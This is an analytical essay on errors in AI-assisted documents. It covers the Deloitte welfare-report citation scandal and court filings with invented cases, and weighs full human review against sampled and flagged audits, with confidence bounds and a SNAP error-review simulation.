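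Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in it, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The first he noticed was a nonexistent book credited to a colleague. Emails and letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that the department asked Deloitte about the errors on 22 August, seven weeks after the report, because a journalist had got in touch.

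In a letter later released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte traced the errors to two small jobs at the end of the project. Staff had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, for which they supplied the full source list. They reviewed the output but corrected only some of the errors. A manager designing a stop control for this project would probably have worried about the AI analysis of the welfare system's code rather than the formatting of footnotes.

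The search for the same fault went reasonably well. Deloitte rechecked the whole report and found more errors. It also replaced a companion document from June, and its *Statement of Assurance* (2025) acknowledges that the earlier version had faulty citations too.

Notifying the client went less well. Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors, but the employment department replied that nobody had told it AI was the cause. It asked for a publishable statement of the corrections and an explanation of how Deloitte had verified the citations. Deloitte sent new versions on 26 September, followed by marked-up copies in an email headed "Not for distribution".

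Deloitte's list of changes included a new disclosure about AI, but it mentioned only the code analysis, which the client had approved in advance, and not the tools that had produced the bad citations. Jacobs, in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund*, therefore blamed the code analysis for the false references.

Jacobs also reports that the reference list shrank from 141 works to 127 and that an invented quotation from a federal judge was removed. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed. Rudge objected to how the report was corrected. According to Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, he told reporters that some invented references had been replaced with five or more new ones, which suggested that the original claims had never been based on any particular source.

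Rudge has a good point about the individual claims. The journalist had asked about a real article that the report cited under the wrong title. The report used it to support a design principle, but the article made a different argument, and correcting the title would not have made it support the principle. Deloitte's main findings may still be right if they came from examining the code, but a reader can't tell from a corrected reference list which findings did.

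Deloitte's account of what went wrong also changed. In September, it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its policies. In an apology the next month, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". A record of who had checked each citation would have shown which account was correct.

CFO Dive confirms that Deloitte repaid its final instalment of A$97,587.11. This was about 22% of the contract, which was worth roughly A$440,000. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that a third version replaced the September version on 3 February 2026, seven months after the first.

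In 2026 Deloitte had similar trouble in Western Australia with a report on merging three universities. The report contained invented references, and two of its totals were wrong by A$260 million and A$311 million, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*. Recalculating the totals in a spreadsheet would have caught both errors. The state demanded a full refund of A$166,000 and suspended the firm from most government contracts for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. Deloitte called the errors minor and said they did not affect its cost-benefit analysis.

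### Court filings that cite invented cases

Court filings provide many more examples. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases worldwide involving AI-invented material by 23 November 2026. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI and doesn't consider the total very large. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK as of 28 October.

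These are minimum figures. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally counts a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) points out that courts probably miss many fabrications and don't mention all those they spot. It adds that most US state trial court decisions never reach the databases available to the blog.

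The decline may also partly reflect a shift towards errors that are harder to see. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a US federal appeals court observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. A clerk can check that a case exists by searching for its name, but has to read the case to check a quotation from it.

A corrected draft needs its own review. After his law clerk found invented quotations in a brief, a Louisiana lawyer asked the AI system Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him US$1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

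A promise to be more careful is not a stop control. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had cited an invented precedent, promised not to repeat the mistake, and then done it again (Scientific American, *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*). There may also be no colleague to stop a bad filing. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves.

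If the court has already relied on an invented case, withdrawing the filing isn't enough. Belanger (2025) reports in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* that a Georgia trial judge sided with a party whose filing apparently cited fake cases, and an appeals panel had to set the order aside. Later readers need a warning too, because lawyers look to old decisions for authority. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis now flag published decisions that contain citations nobody can verify.

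### Harms that correction can't undo

Courts can reverse a wrong order and make the lawyer at fault pay the other side's costs, but they can't give back the months the other side spent under the order. A New York judge, quoted in the Straits Times article, also worried about the reputations of judges whose names were falsely attached to invented opinions. A correction may never reach everyone who saw the false version.

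Other documents cause harm that money doesn't repair. A firm can recall tablets, but not the ones patients have already swallowed. A hospital can add a missing allergy to a patient's note, but that doesn't undo a reaction the patient has already had. If a letter mistakenly reveals someone's diagnosis to an employer, the sender can ask for it back, but the employer will still know the diagnosis.

The harm from lost income is only partly reversible. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, examined whether agencies had lawfully used automated processes to cancel job seekers' income support under the framework that Deloitte reviewed. An agency can repay a cancelled benefit with interest, but the repayment won't restore a home the person has lost because they couldn't pay the rent.

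An automated decision can cause permanent harm simply because it is reversed too late. The AEPD gives the example of a decision about catching a flight, which can take effect before a person has time to intervene. Reversing it the next day doesn't put the passenger on the missed flight, so a stop is only useful before such a decision is released.

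## When can checks on a sample replace review of every draft?

Checking a sample is enough when an organisation produces many similar documents, has audited enough of them to know that errors are rare, and can undo the harm from any errors it misses. Routine letters fit these conditions much better than master production records do. For some documents the law already settles the question, since the FDA wants a person to clear every AI output, but people disagree about whether the law should require this.

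### The case for each side

The best argument for reviewing every draft is that a sample protects only the documents in it. If an office checks one letter in ten, nine out of ten wrong refusals go out without anyone having a chance to stop them. Proof that the tool is reliable doesn't fully answer this objection. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that where mistakes are costly, people care about the absolute number of failures, which rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. An office that cuts its error rate from 2% to 0.5% but sends 10,000 letters instead of 1,000 goes from 20 wrong letters to 50.

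Opponents of reviewing every draft think that routine approval takes time and adds little protection. The lawyers writing in National Law Review suggest a "reasonable basis" standard, which would let a firm review less as it validated the tool's reliability, and they expect this to encourage innovation. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, goes further and calls full review of general-purpose AI incoherent. An officer can weigh a narrow tool's score against everything else they know, but a general-purpose system does the officer's analysis, so checking it properly means repeating that analysis and losing the time saved.

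Checking a draft is often much quicker than writing one. In OpenAI's GDPval study, experts needed about a quarter as long to grade a draft as to do the task. But as the queue grows, a reviewer who checks every draft has less time for each. Suppose she has 400 minutes a day for 200 letters, 10 of which contain an error, and an error takes five minutes to find on average, as in the search model's example. If she spends two minutes on every letter, she catches about 3.3 errors. If she instead spends 20 minutes on each of 20 letters chosen at random, she catches about one.

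Even hurried review can correct more errors than a careful sample, unless the errors show up only in a source that takes three minutes to open. But hurried review understates the tool's error rate, because it finds errors in fewer than 2% of letters when the true figure is 5%. Sampling for enough days would give an estimate of about 5%.

Sampling postpones the workload problem but doesn't solve it permanently. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year and staff numbers stay the same, cutting the load by 95% postpones the overload by 11.4 years. Doubling the staff postpones it by 2.6 years. The paper is about patent offices, courts and journals, which can't control how much people send them. A benefits office or drug company has more control over how many drafts it produces.

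### Legitimacy and blame

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, objects to relying on human review at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. People mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them, and the promise of a human check lets agencies adopt faulty or controversial tools without fixing their problems. Better reviewers would not remove the second flaw, because an agency could still point to them to justify a tool it should never have adopted.

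Green's alternative would require the agency to first show that the tool is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that its reviewers can do their job. The public would then have to approve. This proposal does not support sampling, and a company that cites Green to drop its reviewers would still have to produce the evidence he asks for.

When a system fails, its human reviewer may take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, protecting the technology's reputation as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, the operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level and shut off pumps they should have left running. Early headlines blamed human error, although the control room's design had misled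 the operators, and managers had ignored a recurring fault.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technicians couldn't have known, and the blame went to the manufacturer. A document reviewer may be equally unable to see a silent error, but has signed a statement that they reviewed the text. Drapeau writes that a person and a model can share the work but not the signature. The signature probably makes document reviewers easier to blame than the Therac-25 technicians.

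### What a person adds besides catching errors

Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because society can't hold a machine to account in the same way. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) broaden this reply in *Humans in the Loop*, listing nine reasons for putting a person into an automated decision, only one of which is correcting errors. A person can also explain the decision, treat the applicant with dignity, answer for the outcome or slow the process down. Some of these reasons hold even if the reviewer catches no errors.

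One of their examples supports both sides. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and, if they didn't reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of review. But the figures suggest that reviewers helped and still left many false accusations in place.

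Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can assess a case on its own merits, rather than by generalising from earlier cases. If so, an applicant whose letter falls outside the sample misses out on that individual assessment, even when the letter is right. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, disagrees and favours a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He points out that US courts treat accuracy as a property of the whole process, and that machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks both can do. He cites Flint, Michigan, where community pressure led the city to give up an effective tool for finding defective water pipes and return to human decisions, which found far fewer.

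Huq's argument is strong for decisions about water pipes, where there is no applicant to hear from. It is weaker for a benefits refusal, where the applicant may know something that isn't in the file. An office could deal with this by sampling the letters and giving a human decision to anyone who appeals. However, *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that existing appeal processes developed around human errors, and it isn't obvious whether the person hearing an appeal should rely on the information that the algorithm used. An appeal officer who starts from the same AI summary could easily repeat its mistake. Appeals also can't replace an audit, because few people appeal.

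Accountability doesn't require a person to read every draft. A named manager can answer for the choice of tool, the size of the sample and the decision to release the rest unread. This would also meet much of Elish's objection, because the manager, unlike a reviewer with two minutes per letter, controls those things.

### How many clean drafts are enough?

Suppose an organisation audits k randomly chosen drafts and finds no errors. If a share q of all drafts is faulty and errors are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^k. The highest error rate that would still give a clean audit 5% of the time is

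q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. With 95% confidence, the error rate is below this bound. If the auditors catch only a share h of the errors, a clean audit limits q·h rather than q, so the bound becomes about 3/(k·h):

| Audited drafts, all clean | Error rate below, if auditors catch every error | If they catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 4.4% | 11% |
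| 140 | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| 352 | 0.85% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.75% |

The third row matches the example in which checking stops being worth the time at an error rate of about 0.85%. Lijo uses the example to argue that a tool must prove reliable on the actual work, rather than on a leaderboard, before people stop reviewing its output.

A tool has to be considerably better than the threshold to have a good chance of passing. A tool with an error rate of 0.5%, which meets the threshold, would get through 352 drafts without an error only 17% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would fail 30% of the time. The organisation can allow for one error by auditing about 560 drafts instead, but it has to choose that plan in advance. If it finds an error and keeps adding drafts until the figures look acceptable, it no longer has 95% confidence.

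In Lijo's own experiment, a cheaper AI model wrote 140 financial briefs, and software that compared them with the companies' accounts found no errors. At the costs he had set, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. About 67 clean briefs are enough to rule that out, so the audit succeeded. In a comparison using 20 of the drafts, an AI reviewer checked every line and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

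The review was therefore a waste in this case, though Lijo notes that the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings. If briefs from the same set were always either all right or all wrong, the audit would contain just 20 independent results, and the bound would be about 14%.

### What makes an audit out of date

The calculation applies only to the system that produced the audited drafts. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), a paper on certifying systems that filter large collections, requires the system to be fixed before anyone sees the audit results. If a team audits 352 drafts, adjusts the prompt to fix the problems it found and then counts the same drafts as clean, it has proved nothing about the new prompt.

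A new model version has the same effect, because it may make errors that the old one didn't. Drapeau adds that a supplier can change the hidden instructions or safety filters. Unless the contract requires notice, the customer may not know that its audit is no longer valid.

The type of document matters as much as the version. Drapeau contrasts using a model to find and summarise old manufacturing deviations with using it to work out the probable cause of a new one. The model and the records are the same, but success at the first task is poor evidence of success at the second. Similarly, 352 clean letters about salaried applicants don't show that letters about self-employed applicants will be clean.

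Omissions are the hardest problem. If auditors read only the draft, h may be close to zero for omissions, and no number of clean drafts gives a useful bound. An organisation therefore has to measure h, for example by planting errors in drafts, including omissions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that if nobody knows how reliable the human auditors are, one verdict per draft generally can't establish the true accuracy. The paper suggests having several people judge the same outputs, or having an expert settle disagreements.

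These audits are practical at high volume. At 20 minutes each, 352 audits take about 117 hours. An office that writes 12,500 letters a year and repeats the audit for four model versions would spend about 470 hours on audits, while reviewing every letter at the same depth would take nearly 4,200. But a drug company that writes 60 master production records a year would need almost six years to collect 352, and the model would change many times before then.

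Firms could pool their evidence. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review raise the possibility of a voluntary programme in which the FDA assesses AI tools itself, which could save every manufacturer from validating the same tool separately. Each firm would still need some audits of its own because it would have its own source documents and prompts.

### Full review, random samples and flagged drafts

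A third option is to let software flag suspicious drafts and have people check only those. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, a check takes 10 minutes, and reviewers correct half of the faulty drafts they see. The table assumes the software flags drafts at the single prompt's rates in the omission test by Fox and colleagues, about 37% of faulty notes and 6% of clean ones.

| | Drafts checked | Hours | Faulty drafts corrected | Faulty drafts released |
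|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft | 1,000 | 167 | 10 | 10 |
| Random 10% | 100 | 17 | 1 | 19 |
| Flagged drafts only | about 68 | 11 | about 4 | about 16 |

Reviewing a random sample corrects no more errors per hour than full review, but it measures the error rate. It can therefore show when a tool has got worse, though often after many faulty documents have gone out. Reviewing only flagged drafts corrects more than five times as many errors per hour in this example, but it leaves most of the faulty drafts uncorrected and doesn't show how many there are.

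The usual remedy is to also audit a random sample of the unflagged drafts. This matters most if the checking software tends to miss the same errors as the drafting system. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which proposes a way to check AI-produced research, warns that if every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the claim will appear to have no problems. Only a person who knows what the claim was supposed to mean will notice the error.

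An organisation can also use both methods, depending on the harm at stake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people approve each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people, and monitor the rest. A benefits office might review every refusal but only a sample of approvals, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without food, which is worse than the money lost through a wrong approval.

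### A simulation of US food assistance

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, compared ways of choosing which cases to review in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. From October 2027, states will have to cover part of the cost of benefits if their overpayments and underpayments together make up 6% or more of all benefits. States can lower this error rate by having an experienced worker recheck cases before paying benefits, but they don't have enough staff to recheck every case.

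The AI in this study checks caseworkers' decisions rather than writing them. No AI system read any case files. Instead, Chohlas-Wood took errors that government auditors had found in 2024 cases and simulated which ones each method would correct. A risk model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and the reviewer then searches chosen categories, such as earned income. An AI flag points to one discrepancy. In the combined method, the reviewer checks all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searches the cases without flags.

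These are the main assumptions:

| | Ordinary search | AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | 10 minutes per category | 5 minutes per flag |
| Reviewer's success | 50% chance of correcting all errors in the category | 80% chance of correcting a real error |
| Reliability of the flags | Not applicable | AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and 80% of flags are real |

Chohlas-Wood also assumed that AI can't detect income that the applicant never reported, because nothing in the file would reveal it.

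On those assumptions, the combined method brought the rate below 6% in 26 of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%. Risk scores alone did so in 25, and AI flags alone in 19. Where both risk scores and the combined method succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time. AI flags alone quickly brought the rate below 6% in California, but in Massachusetts they ran out of detectable errors before the rate fell that far.

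Much of the cost advantage follows from the assumptions. In an hour, reviewers check 12 flags and correct an average of 7.7 errors, because 80% of the flags identify real errors and reviewers correct 80% of those. An hour of ordinary searching covers six categories and would correct only three errors even if every category contained one. The assumed 10 minutes per category also seems to favor AI. In a state that Chohlas-Wood uses as a benchmark, experienced workers checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes per case, whereas the simulation allows 20.

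He also tested other values, one at a time. Risk scores alone cost 3.5 times as much as the combined method when he assumed that ordinary searches took five minutes per category, and 2.8 times as much when he assumed that 80% of those searches succeeded. The combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions in every test, so its advantage is fairly robust, but the factor of seven depends on the values he assumed.

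He did not separately vary the share of flags that are real. In the scribe example with omissions in 15% of notes, only about half of the single prompt's flags would have been real. At that rate, reviewers would need 10 minutes per real error instead of about six, and the combined method would probably still take less time. But more cases would carry a false flag, and under the combined method reviewers never search a flagged case for anything else, so a false flag about rent could stop a reviewer from finding a mistake in the wages.

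This rule also makes the reviewers' performance more important than the software's. When AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, the combined method still succeeded in 25 of the 27 jurisdictions, because reviewers later searched the unflagged cases. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors flagged to them, it succeeded in 24. When reviewers also searched the unflagged categories of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia, fell below the threshold, but usually at a higher cost.
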